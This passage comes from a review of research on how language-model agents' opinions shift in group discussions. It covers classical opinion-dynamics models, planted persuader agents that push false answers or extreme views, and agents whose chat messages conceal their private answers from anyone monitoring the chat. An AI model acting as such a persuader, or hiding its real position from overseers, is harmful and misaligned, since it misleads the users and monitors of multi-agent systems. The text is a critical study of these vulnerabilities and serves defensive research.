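If two agents both hold an opinion of 0.60 and both have an anchor of 0.95, the neighbour term is zero because they already agree. With β at 0.34, roughly the reported average, each agent still moves toward the anchor, to 0.72. The rule reduces to DeGroot's model when β is zero, and to Friedkin and Johnsen's when the anchor equals the starting opinion.

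Because the anchor makes it easier for the rule to fit any data, runs left out of the fitting are a fairer test. A score of 1 means the rule predicts every change in opinion, and 0 means it does no better than predicting the average change. For Llama, the anchor rule scored 0.44 and the classical rules about 0.05. For Qwen, the anchor rule scored 0.08, slightly below the classical rules. For gpt-oss, it scored −0.94, while the classical rules scored 0.13. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that their positive result depends on one model.

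Agents can move outside the starting range without an anchor if they treat each other's agreement as independent confirmation. They can then become more confident than any of them was at the start, even when they are copies of one model reading the same symptoms, as these were. Asking each agent to revise its answer without seeing another's would help separate the two explanations, because an anchor should pull an isolated agent just as strongly.

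### Social pressure as energy

The models so far treat opinions as points on a scale. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) instead adapted the Ising model, which physicists use to explain how tiny magnets in a material line up. They ran over 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents and eight rounds of messages. The agents chose between two answers to a maths problem, or agreed or disagreed with a political statement. Each agent had "friendly" or "unfriendly" links to some of the others, and its prompt grouped incoming messages by whether the agent tended to agree or disagree with their source.

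The total pressure in a group, which physicists would call its energy, is:

E = −½ Σ J_ij s_i s_j − Σ g_i s_i

Each agent's answer s is +1 or −1. J is +1 for a friendly link, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 for none, and g is the agent's own leaning on the question. The first sum runs over every pair of agents twice, hence the half. Pressure is low when friends agree, opponents disagree and agents follow their own leanings. Agents tend to move towards lower pressure, but not always:

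probability of answering +1 = σ(β Σ J_ij s_j + g_i)

The function σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)) turns any number into a probability, and β sets the strength of social influence. With β = 1 and no leaning, an agent with three friends chooses +1 with a probability of 73% if two of them favour it and one doesn't, and 95% if all three do.

Tests with scripted majorities show this kind of S-shaped response, which can turn a small lead into a large one. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* gives the closely related rule that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to their agents. An agent picks an option with probability ½[tanh(βm) + 1], where m is that option's lead over the other. When 60% of the group supports an option, m is 0.2. At β = 1, an agent then picks that option about 60% of the time, so the split stays the same. At β = 2, the agent picks it about 69% of the time and the lead grows. Agreement therefore requires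 β above 1. Because β falls as groups get larger, the largest group that can agree is the one at which β reaches 1.

El and colleagues sort groups into three regimes. In *indifference*, agents waver. In *polarization*, they hold firm opinions on opposite sides, and in *consensus* they hold firm opinions on the same side. Groups mostly began indifferent and moved towards consensus. The early indifference is partly a product of the design, because the researchers kept only the questions on which agents' repeated answers varied most. They also set the boundaries to put a third of all observations in each regime, so only the movement between regimes is informative.

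Predicting individual agents required fitting friendly and unfriendly links separately. Friendly links were much stronger. In six of eight combinations of model and question type, messages from sources an agent "tends to disagree with" still pulled it slightly towards their answer. Only GPT-4o mini, on political statements, clearly moved away. The pull towards agreement makes polarization hard to maintain.

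On new questions, the fitted rule predicted agents' next answers with 75–86% accuracy, on a measure that gives 50% to a rule that always predicts no change. Given only the starting answers, it scored 61–77% over the whole discussion, compared with 53–65% for assuming that no agent switched. It did about as well for a mixed group of 64 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though only on the network used to fit it. Its forecasts of the share of groups that would keep, lose or reverse their majority were off by three to five percentage points on average. It can't reliably predict which of these a particular group will do, because identical groups often ended differently when rerun.

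Discussion improved the maths answers. Majorities switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong, and neighbours with the correct answer had somewhat more influence than those with a wrong one. The agents had to answer without working through the problem, so the only reasoning they saw was the short explanations in their neighbours' messages.

### The drift on political statements

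Three of the four models drifted to the right on 12 political statements, which were balanced so that agreeing was left-leaning for half and right-leaning for the other half. The share of groups on the right-leaning side rose from 75% to 96% for Gemma 3n, from 52% to 67% for Qwen3.5 9B and from 30% to 37% for GPT-4o mini. Llama 3.1 8B stayed at about 53%.

This seems to contradict the earlier debates, in which Republican agents moved towards Democrat positions. However, the 480 groups per model shared the same few statements, so a handful of statements could produce the whole drift. Some statements also mix politics with a narrower claim. An agent can agree that "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy", which counts as right-leaning, and still support the mandate. There was also no solo run to show whether discussion caused the shift. Llama had a different problem. It drifted towards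 one answer label regardless of what the label stood for, and the share of its groups on the +1 side fell from 39% to 16% across all the questions.

### An adjustable rule

In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) used a separate program to update agents' beliefs, instead of estimating how the language model updates them. The program stores each agent's belief as a probability. One model call turns the belief into a spoken comment, and another rates how far the comment supports each side. The program then updates the listeners' beliefs.

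An agent's stubbornness is a number, κ, that works like a count of the evidence it has already seen. If an agent at 0.5 hears a comment that fully supports one side, its belief rises to 0.75 with κ = 1, to 0.60 with κ = 4, and to only 0.53 with κ = 16. Evidence from the discussion loses 30% of its weight each time the agent hears a new comment, but the starting evidence never fades. In the long run, the starting opinion keeps a weight of 0.3κ/(0.3κ + 1), which is 23% for κ = 1 and 83% for κ = 16. This is the Friedkin–Johnsen model with a known susceptibility. Without fading, new evidence would eventually outweigh the starting opinion however stubborn the agent was, and everyone would agree.

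Akbar and colleagues tested the layer with 20 agents discussing transport in a fictional town. Final beliefs matched the Friedkin–Johnsen prediction very closely (R² of 0.93 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match). Because the program made the agents follow that model, the match shows that the rule still holds when beliefs are passed through language, not that agents follow it naturally. A minority of agents that never changed their beliefs shifted the others gradually as it grew from 5% to 40% of the group, with no tipping point. This also follows from the mathematics, since a rule based on averages has no threshold.

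The layer's most useful result came from very pliable agents. Their starting beliefs averaged 0.50, and their final agreement should have been 0.50 too. Groups running on GPT-5.4 ended at 0.50 and GPT-5.4 mini at 0.44, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 groups ended at 0.15 and Llama 4 Scout groups at 0.01. Either the comments or the readings of them had leaned slightly to one side each time, and the error accumulated in pliable agents. It couldn't build up in more stubborn agents because they kept returning to their starting beliefs.

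### Why the studies disagree

Abedini and colleagues report that the Friedkin–Johnsen model describes agents well, as do He and colleagues. Pokharel and Dantu dispute this, and Probine and colleagues find that the model's distinctive term hardly matters. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting findings.

| Study | Agents and length | What the numbers measure | Finding |
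|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 5, for 20 rounds | Tone of posts about a fictional person | Classical models fit some language models well |
| Yazici and colleagues | 20, for 80 rounds | Rated support on real topics | Groups agree, but not where DeGroot predicts |
| Probine and colleagues | 30, posting at random times | Similarity to texts for and against | A shared pull matters most |
| Pokharel and Dantu | 3, with 5 revisions | Stated probability of a disease | Opinions leave the starting range, mostly with Llama |
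| El and colleagues | 32, for 8 rounds | Repeated two-way votes | An S-shaped rule predicts many switches |
| Akbar and colleagues | 20, for 20 rounds | Beliefs stored by a program | Friedkin–Johnsen holds because the program enforces it |

The kind of test probably matters most. Yazici and colleagues fixed the weights beforehand and predicted the end of an 80-round discussion, whereas He and colleagues chose the weights after the discussion to predict one round ahead. A pull of 5% per round would barely affect a prediction one round ahead, but over 80 rounds it would add up and make the prediction badly wrong.

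The topic also matters, since a model has no settled opinion of Noah but may well have one on vaccines or bitcoin. The choice of language model matters as well. Llama 3.1 showed the strongest pull in the work by Probine and colleagues and the clearest anchors in the work by Pokharel and Dantu.

Part of the dispute is about how to define the fixed opinion in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Abedini and colleagues describe it as an innate belief, which may come from training or from the system prompt. If that belief can differ from the first opinion an agent states, their model has the same form as the hidden-anchor rule, and both can take opinions outside the starting range. If the fixed opinion is the first stated opinion, as it is for He and colleagues, the Friedkin–Johnsen model keeps opinions within that range.

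A shared pull or an S-shaped rule could also explain why some groups in Fadel and colleagues' study became more extreme. Researchers could measure the pull separately by running agents alone, then fit both an averaging rule with a pull and an S-shaped rule to the same transcripts. This would show which rule the agents follow.

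## Discussions with a planted persuader

In the mathematical models, a single agent that never changes its opinion can pull a whole group towards it. To test this on language-model agents, researchers plant one or a few persuaders in a group of ordinary agents and tell the persuaders to keep arguing for a fixed opinion or a false answer. The persuaders state their view confidently, answer doubts politely and support any agent that starts to agree. Groups that discuss the same questions without a persuader serve as the control.

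### One false answer among ten agents

Huang and colleagues ran 16-round discussions among ten agents, with zero, one or three persuaders. They took 143 questions from three public sets of factual questions (CounterFact, PopQA and SimpleQA). For example, when the question was who wrote *The Kraken Wakes*, the persuaders argued for Muriel Spark instead of the correct answer, John Wyndham. The researchers kept only questions for which a screening model almost never produced the chosen false answer on its own, so when that answer appeared in a discussion, it almost certainly came from the persuaders. They ran every question on six models with each number of persuaders, for a total of 2,574 discussions.

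In groups without a persuader, 0.6% of the ordinary agents privately gave the false answer after the last round. The figure was 44.8% with one persuader and 60.5% with three. About 80% of the change had occurred by round four.

The exception was gpt-oss-120b, which was the least affected of the six models after one round with three persuaders (23%) and the most affected at the end (76%). A short test would therefore have ranked it as the safest. On CounterFact, gpt-oss-120b and Tencent's Hy3 each knew 85% of the answers beforehand, but with three persuaders, gpt-oss-120b agents ended on the false answer for 80% of the facts they had known, compared with 25% for Hy3 agents.

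### What agents said and what they answered in private

In one discussion, three persuaders claimed that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies, though the correct answer was Amsterdam. An ordinary agent called Grace privately answered Orchies both before and after the second round. In the chat between those answers, she only remarked that many people had come across Amsterdam as the answer and asked what explained the discrepancy, so a reader of the transcript would have thought she was undecided.

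Her case was typical. With three persuaders, ordinary agents privately held the false answer in 51.6% of exposed turns (those taken after a persuader had spoken) but endorsed it in the chat in only 19.7%. The table breaks down what agents wrote by their private answer.

| Message in the chat | Private answer true | Private answer false |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses the false answer | 2.3% | 34.3% |
| Hedges or avoids the issue | about 36% | 57.8% |
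| Rejects the false answer | 61.9% | 7.4% |

Agents with the true answer almost never pretended to agree with the false claim, but they left it unchallenged in more than a third of their turns. Agents with the false answer mostly hedged or talked about something else. Huang and colleagues call this hidden infection and compare it to the effect of small minorities in human groups, which tend to change people's private judgments more than their public behaviour.

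"Hidden" doesn't mean that the agents were concealing anything, since their instructions asked them to chat naturally and didn't ask them to state an answer. Once three persuaders have said "Orchies", an agent that agrees has little reason to repeat it, while one that disagrees has an obvious reason to speak. The language model that labelled the messages may also have missed some implicit endorsements. Whatever the cause, the agreement is hard to see for anyone monitoring the chat.

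Timing explains little of the gap between agents' messages and their private answers. The researchers asked for private answers between rounds, so an agent might have changed its answer after speaking. But 87.7% of the false answers recorded after a round had already been given before it. Among agents that gave the false answer both before and after a round, 57.6% of messages still hedged or avoided the issue.

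### Whether the private answer only repeats the chat

A more serious objection is that the private question was worded so that agents could answer it by summarising the chat. They might also have matched their answers to their own earlier messages, which the prompt labelled as theirs.

Huang and colleagues tested both possibilities by putting new questions to the same agents on a sample of the saved transcripts.

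| Private question, after the last round | Share giving the false answer |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 58.8% |
| What do you yourself believe? | 53.1% |
| The same, with the agent's own messages unmarked | 53.9% |
| What did the group settle on? | 61.5% |

Asking for the agent's own belief lowered the share giving the false answer by about six percentage points, and hiding which messages the agent had written made no real difference. The agents could tell the group's answer from their own, since 13.7% of those that said the group had settled on the false answer gave the true one for themselves. The effect of the wording varied by model, with the share falling from 69.8% to 54.8% for Gemma 4 but staying at about 67% for Mistral Small.

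So most of the false answers were more than summaries of the discussion. They still depended on the recent messages, which were included with every version of the question. Before the discussion began, the same agents had given the false answer only 0.2% of the time. That dependence is not very reassuring if an agent next votes, writes a report or uses a tool while the conversation is still in its context.

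### One listener and nine

If agents corrected each other, a persuader should succeed less often with nine listeners than with one. Huang and colleagues reran a sample of the questions with one persuader and a single ordinary agent. The lone agent ended on the false answer 45.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% for agents in the full group, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

Adding ordinary agents had large and opposite effects on different models, which the average hides. It cut the rate from 83.3% to 45.9% for gpt-oss-120b but raised it from 46.7% to 70.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The figures for single models are rough because there were only ten questions from each set, but they don't suggest that adding ordinary agents is a dependable defence.

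The larger group weakened the persuader's influence surprisingly little, given that the persuader wrote half of all messages in the pair and only a tenth in the group. Ordinary agents who had adopted the false answer probably began persuading others. In the groups with three persuaders, an agent without the false answer had a 9% chance of adopting it in a given round if no other ordinary agent held it, and a 66% chance if five or more did. Part of this rise must come from differences between questions, since a question on which agents yield easily will produce both more converts and more switching. Comparing rounds within the same question would help remove that effect.

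Agents that endorsed the false answer in public were also more likely to adopt it in private. Among agents that held the true answer and spoke first in a round, 27.8% of those that endorsed the false answer held it privately by the end of the round, compared with 1.8% of those that corrected it. The endorsement came before the switch, but it may have been a sign of wavering rather than the cause.

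### Agents that keep the truth to themselves

In other studies, agents do the opposite, agreeing in public but disagreeing in private, like the lone dissenters who returned to their first answer after a debate.

In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) put 20 agents in each group and told 16 of them that they privately opposed a norm, such as a rule that everyone must return to the office. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of these opponents failed to oppose the norm in the discussion. This is a broad measure of conformity, because it includes neutral messages. The prompt also told opponents that they wanted to fit in. When YS removed that line and the description of what others supposedly thought, the range was still 52% to 92%. However, YS asked for private opinions only before the discussion, so the experiment couldn't detect opponents who had changed their minds.

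YS then inserted one message from a dissenter who asked whether anyone else had concerns. Open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of scenarios for seven of the eight models, and in 48% for GPT-4o. The dissenter usually failed even though 16 agents privately agreed, whereas the persuaders in the factual discussions often succeeded after starting with no allies. Those persuaders also had 16 rounds to repeat themselves.

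Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, had two agents discuss a decision, such as whether to submit a manuscript early, and asked for a confidential answer at every turn. One agent depended on the other, for example as a junior researcher depends on a senior one. When the prompt made open disagreement costly, the dependent agent's public and confidential positions differed in roughly 40% of turns, up from about 3%. The rate was about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

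The two patterns are compatible. In these experiments the prompt gave the agent both a private opinion and a reason to hide it, so the pressure was mostly normative. When the question is factual, the agent has no private opinion to protect and no reason to please others, so the persuaders' messages act as information about the answer.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when silence stops a group from recovering. Their model follows agents whose private answer differs from the majority's. Such an agent states the majority's answer with probability *c*, and if it does so, it also adopts that answer in private with probability *a*. If it speaks its mind instead, the disagreement around it may lead it to reconsider. The net rate at which reconsidering moves agents towards the truth is γ. A small minority with the right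 answer grows only if *c* is below a critical value:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

If γ is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the minority can recover as long as agents hide their disagreement less than 55% of the time. If *a* is 0.1, the limit rises to 86%, because agents that pretend to agree can still speak up later.

The researchers tested the model on puzzles whose clues they had divided among the agents. Making every agent state the majority's answer removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. Making agents always state their private answer helped only GPT-4o-mini, the one language model of the four tested that had often stated an answer that differed from its private one. The estimate of *c* includes agents that the majority had persuaded since the previous round, so it overstates how much dissent agents withheld.

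### A persuader in a debate

In a debate, agents answer a problem and revise their answers after reading each other's reasoning. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report in *When collaboration fails* that one persuasive adversary lowered a group's accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds didn't reliably help, and neither did simple warnings in the prompt. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024) had already found that more agents or rounds made little difference.

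Kraidia and colleagues also found that two common ways of improving answers can make the attack stronger: generating several candidate answers and picking the best, and looking up supporting documents. Both can make a flawed argument seem more credible, and looking up documents can do so even when the documents are poor.

Which models are listening can matter more than how many there are. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, had three agents debate hard maths problems for five rounds. They counted how often at least one honest agent ended up wrong on problems that all the honest agents had solved at the start. With three honest Llama 3.1 70B agents and no persuader, this happened on 13.6% of those problems. The figure rose to 30.8% when one of the three was a persuader, and fell to 6.1% when gpt-oss-120b then replaced one of the two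 remaining honest agents.

Nilayam and colleagues credit the mix of models, but gpt-oss-120b may just be better at maths. It is also one of the two honest agents being scored, so its own resistance to persuasion lowers the figure. Scoring only the remaining Llama agent, and adding a different model of equal ability, would show how much the mix contributes.

A group can also look robust only because most of its members never saw the false claim. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave some honest agents a misleading passage and compared debate with a vote among separate agents, keeping the number of misinformed agents the same. When one agent in three was misinformed, debate did no better than the vote. Debate helped only when most agents were misinformed, recovering up to 24 percentage points of accuracy. The misinformed agents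 had not been told to keep defending the passage, so others could correct them, but correction doesn't work on a planted persuader.

### Opinions and wording

On policy questions, a persuader may be pushing agents in a direction they would have taken anyway. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026), 50 agents discussed four topics for ten rounds. All ran on the same small Llama model and read everyone else's opinions and reasons. Up to ten agents always held the strongest opinion in favour (+2 on a scale from −2 to 2), and the ordinary agents started between −1 and 1. The table shows how far the ordinary agents moved on average.

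| Topic | No fixed agents | Two | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety regulation | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.49 |
| Vaccine mandates | 0.66 | 1.01 | 1.89 |
| Stricter immigration policy | 0.78 | 1.15 | 1.91 |
| Climate action | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.92 |

On three of the four topics, the agents drifted a long way towards the favoured side even without fixed agents, so only AI safety regulation gives a nearly clean measurement of the fixed agents' effect. On climate action, two fixed agents had no visible effect beyond the drift. The experiment never placed fixed agents on the opposing side, so it doesn't show whether they can also move a group against its own leaning.

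Berjawi and colleagues conclude that language amplifies a minority's influence, because a Friedkin–Johnsen model with ten agents whose opinions were fixed moved the rest by only 0.47. That comparison depends on their choice to give starting opinions half the weight in the model. If starting opinions had no weight, simple averaging over all 50 agents would move a neutral agent about 1.8 points in ten rounds, since its distance from +2 would shrink by a fifth each round. The language-model agents moved about that far on three topics and less far on AI safety regulation.

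The study also found that the more fixed agents a group had, the more the other agents' reasons resembled theirs in wording. Berjawi and colleagues argue that wording converged more than opinion, so someone reading the reasons would overestimate how much the group agreed. This is plausible but hard to establish, because the similarity score and the opinion scale have no common unit. They also measured wording only after the last round, so they can't tell whether agents adopted the fixed agents' wording before adopting their opinion.

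*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) gives a reason to expect the opposite error, in which a reader underestimates how much opinions changed. It studies networks of 18 to 42 agents with one persuader, or two on opposite sides, and measures opinions by the probabilities the model gave to seven possible answers. The ordinary agents often used the same kinds of appeal as the persuaders, but only 12.4% of their messages softened a position and under 0.2% announced a reversal. With two persuaders, average opinions ended much closer to the model's own leaning than with one.

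The networks also give some evidence of contagion. With two persuaders, opinions tended to shift after agents saw one persuader's message passed on by an ordinary agent, though usually far less than after they saw it directly. With one persuader, neither direct nor relayed messages were consistently linked to the next change in opinion. No network was run without a persuader for comparison, so some of the changes may have had other causes.

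### Ten comments at the start of a chain

Many working systems pass a judgment from one agent to the next instead of holding a group chat. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) built chains of three agents from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each agent judged whether a Taiwanese official should be removed in the 2025 recall votes, then passed its opinion and reason to the next. All three read the same large file of official evidence, but only the first also read ten real comments from the social network Threads, most of them in favour of recall. These comments took the place of a planted persuader.

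The comments moved the first agent's opinion 0.171 towards recall on a scale from −1 to 1. The second agent's opinion was 0.105 higher than in a matching chain without comments, and the third's was 0.078 higher. The first agent moved 0.28 when it was Claude and 0.07 when it was Gemini. Showing the first agent more comments did not move it further.

Later agents pulled back towards the judgment they had formed from the evidence alone. When the opinion they received differed from that judgment, they changed the opinion 42% of the time, and on average they moved about a quarter of the way back. They moved further when the gap was larger. The prompt encouraged this by presenting the previous opinion as "for reference only" and telling each agent to form its own. More of the shift might remain in a system that tells agents to build on earlier work.

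Most of what survived travelled in the written reasons. Later agents ended 0.097 away from their own judgment when they received the full message and 0.067 away when they received only the reason. With only the opinion and a confidence score, the figure was 0.021. Yet 95% of the reasons repeated no specific claim from the comments, so someone checking the messages for borrowed claims would have found almost nothing. (The reasons did become more negative in tone.)

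### Why influence lasts in a chat and fades along a chain

In the chain, only the first agent sees the comments. In the group chat, every persuader speaks in every round, so an agent that remembers five rounds can always see about five messages from each of them. This continued exposure accounts for part of the difference. In the chain, the later agents shifted by 0.080 less than the first. When Hsu and colleagues showed the comments to all three agents, the later ones shifted by 0.032 more, which closed about 40% of the gap.

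The structure of the conversation probably matters too. An agent in a chain influences one successor, and any of the shift lost at that step is not recovered later. On average, about two thirds of the shift survived each step in these chains, and at that rate 14% would be left after five steps. In a chat, an agent that adopts the false answer speaks to everyone in every round. Suppose each of its messages has a 5% chance of converting each of eight ordinary listeners. It then converts an average of 0.4 listeners per round, or more than one every three rounds, and the false answer spreads as long as few agents switch back.

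Each chain agent also reread the official evidence before answering, while the agents discussing Jan van de Cappelle had only their model's existing knowledge and the other agents' messages. When models pass text along a chain without evidence to reread, the text can drift towards a model's own tendencies. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found such drift in tone, difficulty and length.

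No study has changed these conditions one at a time. A good first experiment would be to silence the persuaders after round four of a group chat, because by round ten the ordinary agents would no longer see any of their messages. If the ordinary agents still gave the false answer then, they would be sustaining it through their own messages.

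## How negative sentiment passes between agents

A planted persuader can change how other agents write as well as what they answer. In the example of the longest river in France, Sol kept the right answer but picked up Ira's contemptuous tone. If Sol's reply then makes a third agent curt, the tone has spread by contagion, even if no agent has changed its answer.

To show that negative sentiment has passed from one agent to the others, researchers have to exclude the negative agent's own messages from the measurement. One agent at −0.8 among four at 0.8 lowers the group's average sentiment to 0.48 even if the other four don't change. Researchers also need to run the same discussion without the negative agent, because tone changes over a conversation even without one. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that exchanges between models generally become more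 agreeable, more positive and less adversarial as they go on, so a group that turns friendly after a hostile message might have done so without it.

### Ten ethical debates

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) put ten ethical questions to two groups of agents. They asked, for example, whether to ban factory farming and whether anyone who is suffering should have a right to euthanasia. A human expert in AI ethics provoked the commercial group, which included ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok-2. Two planted models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, provoked the open-weight group, which included versions of Qwen, Phi and OpenChat.

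The human's instructions were to promote extreme views, question the value of human life and express frustration, anger or disappointment, but to avoid overtly harmful statements. The agents saw these comments labeled as coming from a person. Mistral-OpenOrca argued aggressively, while TinyLlama proposed extreme solutions, such as having AI systems govern people to protect the environment. The provocations therefore mixed a negative tone with radical opinions, and an agent could react to either.

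The study's supplement, *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*, gives the debate settings. Agents spoke in turn, remembered the last ten comments and wrote at most 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) per comment. The program triggered provocations 30%, 50% and 70% of the way through each debate. A debate ended after 50 comments, three repetitive turns in a row or 45 minutes. The researchers analysed 1,029 comments. Two groups debating ten questions each, with a limit of 50 comments per debate, could produce at most 1,000, so some debates must have overrun.

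Every reported debate included a provocateur, so neither group has a baseline. The groups also faced different provocateurs, so a difference between the groups can't be attributed to release type alone.

### When a change of tone counts as a change of opinion

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues inferred changes of opinion from the comments, using an Opinion Stability Index:

index = 0.4 × meaning + 0.3 × complexity + 0.3 × sentiment

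The meaning score is the similarity between a comment and a weighted average of the previous seven comments. The complexity score is 1 minus the change in the text's complexity since the agent's last comment, with the change expressed as a fraction of the full range. The sentiment score is 1 minus the size of the change in sentiment since that comment. The researchers record a change of opinion when an agent's index drops below a threshold that its previous comment had met.

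Suppose an agent's meaning and complexity scores both stay at 0.9, but its sentiment falls from 0.95 to −0.35. That is a change of 1.3, so the sentiment score is 1 − 1.3, or −0.3. The index is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × (−0.3), or 0.54. Had the tone stayed the same, it would have been 0.93. With a threshold of 0.7, the researchers would record a change of opinion even though only the agent's tone had changed. If the agent stayed negative for one more comment and then became positive again, they would record a second change.

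Falls this large were probably rare. The open group's plots show sentiment changing by at most about 0.45 at a time, which would lower the index by only 0.135. That isn't enough to cross the threshold in this example, but it could move a comment across if it was already close.

The other two components also have problems. The meaning score compares an agent with the recent conversation, so an agent can look stable when it joins the others in adopting a provocateur's view, and unstable when it repeats its old view after the others have moved. The complexity measure cuts the text's binary code into blocks of four digits. Only 16 different blocks are possible, and almost any comment of a few sentences will contain nearly all of them. After that, the measure grows mainly with the number of repeats, so it largely tracks the length of the comment.

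The threshold varies by debate:

threshold = median index − ½ × (75th percentile − 25th percentile)

The researchers then raise any result below 0.3 to 0.3 and lower any result above 0.7 to 0.7. Before this adjustment, the formula gives the 25th percentile when the index values are spread symmetrically. About a quarter of the comments therefore fall below the threshold in any debate where the limits don't apply, however steady the opinions are. The share can be much smaller only when opinions are steady enough for the threshold to reach the upper limit.

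The researchers use two further scores to judge whether a provocateur caused a change. The Red Agent Influence Score is meant to detect delayed effects. It gives a weight of 0.7 to the correlation between changes in an agent's index and the size of shifts in the provocateur's comments, over a delay of 5–30% of the debate. If the two agents' comments are similar enough, the score also includes their similarity, with a weight of 0.3. A total above 0.5 counts as influence. A change of opinion lowers the index, so influence should produce a negative correlation, but the formula as printed gives a higher score for a positive one. The researchers' code may handle this differently.

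The Proximity Influence Score is meant to detect immediate effects by averaging how close two comments are in time and in meaning. An average above 0.6 counts as influence. In a 50-comment debate, a provocateur's comment one turn away scores about 0.8 for time, so a similarity in meaning of just over 0.4 is enough, and two comments on the same question could easily reach that. The time window also extends in both directions, so the score can attribute a change to a provocation that came after it.

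The only human validation came from the researchers, who checked some of the debates and used the results to adjust settings such as the index's weights. A more direct test would have been to ask each agent privately for its opinion before and after the debate, much as Huang and colleagues did with factual questions.

### Negative patches with positive scores

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues report few changes of opinion in the commercial group and many in the open group. Where the human had any influence, they attributed one or two changes per agent on each topic to the human, and they attributed up to three to five to the planted models. Llama, which they placed in the commercial group, was the agent most influenced by the human, and OpenChat was the most influenced by the planted models. Sentiment in the commercial group became steadily more positive, while the planted models caused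 "sustained negative patches" in the open group, which then recovered.

The scores behind these patches are in the preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025). They range from 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. Other agents dipped to between 0.7 and 0.9, and the group then returned to between 0.9 and 1.0. These comments were less positive than the rest, but they were still clearly positive. (If the chart averages several debates, a patch of 0.76 could hide one comment at −0.95 among nine at 0.95, but the paper doesn't report any such comments.)

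The commercial group started between 0.5 and 0.7, lower than the open group's supposedly negative periods, and also rose to nearly 1.0. Both groups therefore followed much the same course, which conversations between models tend to follow anyway. Calling this rise resilience in one group and recovery from emotional disruption in the other requires a comparison with undisturbed debates.

The timing also makes the patches harder to attribute to the planted models. They appear 2%, 10% and 13% of the way through the debates, before the first scheduled provocation at 30%. The planted models may also have spoken in ordinary turns, but if so, the schedule can't be used to separate their effect from the way the debates began.

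The preprint's conclusion describes the commercial models as "more sensitive to human intervention", even though its results describe them as stable when a human provoked them.

### What a word count misses

The sentiment scores came from VADER, a program that looks up each word in a rated list. Ratings run from −4 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). VADER adjusts them for negation and emphasis, adds them up to get a total x, and converts it to a score between −1 and 1:

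sentiment = x / √(x² + 15)

In long text, this score stays near the ends of the scale. Suppose a 400-word comment contains twelve words rated 2, such as thanks and praise. Its total is 24 and its score is 0.99. Adding four insults rated −2 lowers the total to 16 but the score only to 0.97. In a one-line message with one word rated 2, the same four insults would give a total of −6 and a score of −0.84. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues recommend VADER because it suits short texts, but their agents could write several paragraphs.

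A comment's length can also change its sentiment score, even if the tone stays the same. A comment with a total of 8 scores 0.90. A comment half as long with the same mix of words has a total of 4 and scores 0.72, which is within the range of the "negative patches". Shorter comments at the start of a debate could therefore produce such a patch without any change in tone. They could also lower the complexity score, so the change in length would affect the stability index through both scores.

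A word list also can't separate a message's subject from its attitude. A gentle message about euthanasia can score as negative because it has to mention death, pain and suffering. A message can also express a chilling view in pleasant words: "With great respect for everyone's thoughtful ideas, I believe a happier planet would have no humans on it." Language models often use such polite phrasing. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) used VADER to compare simulated chats with human ones and found the simulated chats significantly more positive. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came closest to the human pattern.

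Trained classifiers use context and avoid some of these errors, but researchers need to check them on the kind of text they are studying. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) tested four classifiers on 300 hand-labelled messages from Moltbook, a social network for agents. The best classifier agreed with the human labels 84% of the time, and the others agreed 62%, 56% and 39% of the time. Random guessing among the three possible labels would agree about 33% of the time, so the worst classifier was only slightly better than chance.

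### Whether variable agents make a group more resilient

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues see the open group's variability as a strength. They argue that perfect control of advanced AI is mathematically impossible, so developers should build agents that think differently from one another, which they call artificial neurodivergence. Agents that disagree and can change course should be less likely to unite behind a harmful plan.

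A group that starts with a bad idea can correct itself only if some of its members are willing to change their opinions. The preprint makes this point about commercial models, whose stubbornness would become a problem if their values were wrong. But the same willingness helps a provocateur, and the debates don't show which effect is larger, because the researchers compared tone, wording and inferred changes of opinion, but not how often varied and uniform groups ended up endorsing something harmful after the same provocation.

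They also describe the commercial group's steady return to a positive tone as resilience. If both steadiness and variability count as resilience, the debates couldn't have produced evidence against resilience.

Their supplement also gives a mathematical argument. If agents are independent, the chance that all of them turn harmful falls exponentially as the group grows. If each agent has a 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all five members of a group do is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But agents in a discussion read each other's messages, so they aren't independent. If the other four always follow the first, the chance that all five turn harmful is still 10%. One harmful agent may also be enough to cause damage, in which case a larger group is riskier. With five independent agents, the chance that at least one turns harmful is 41%.

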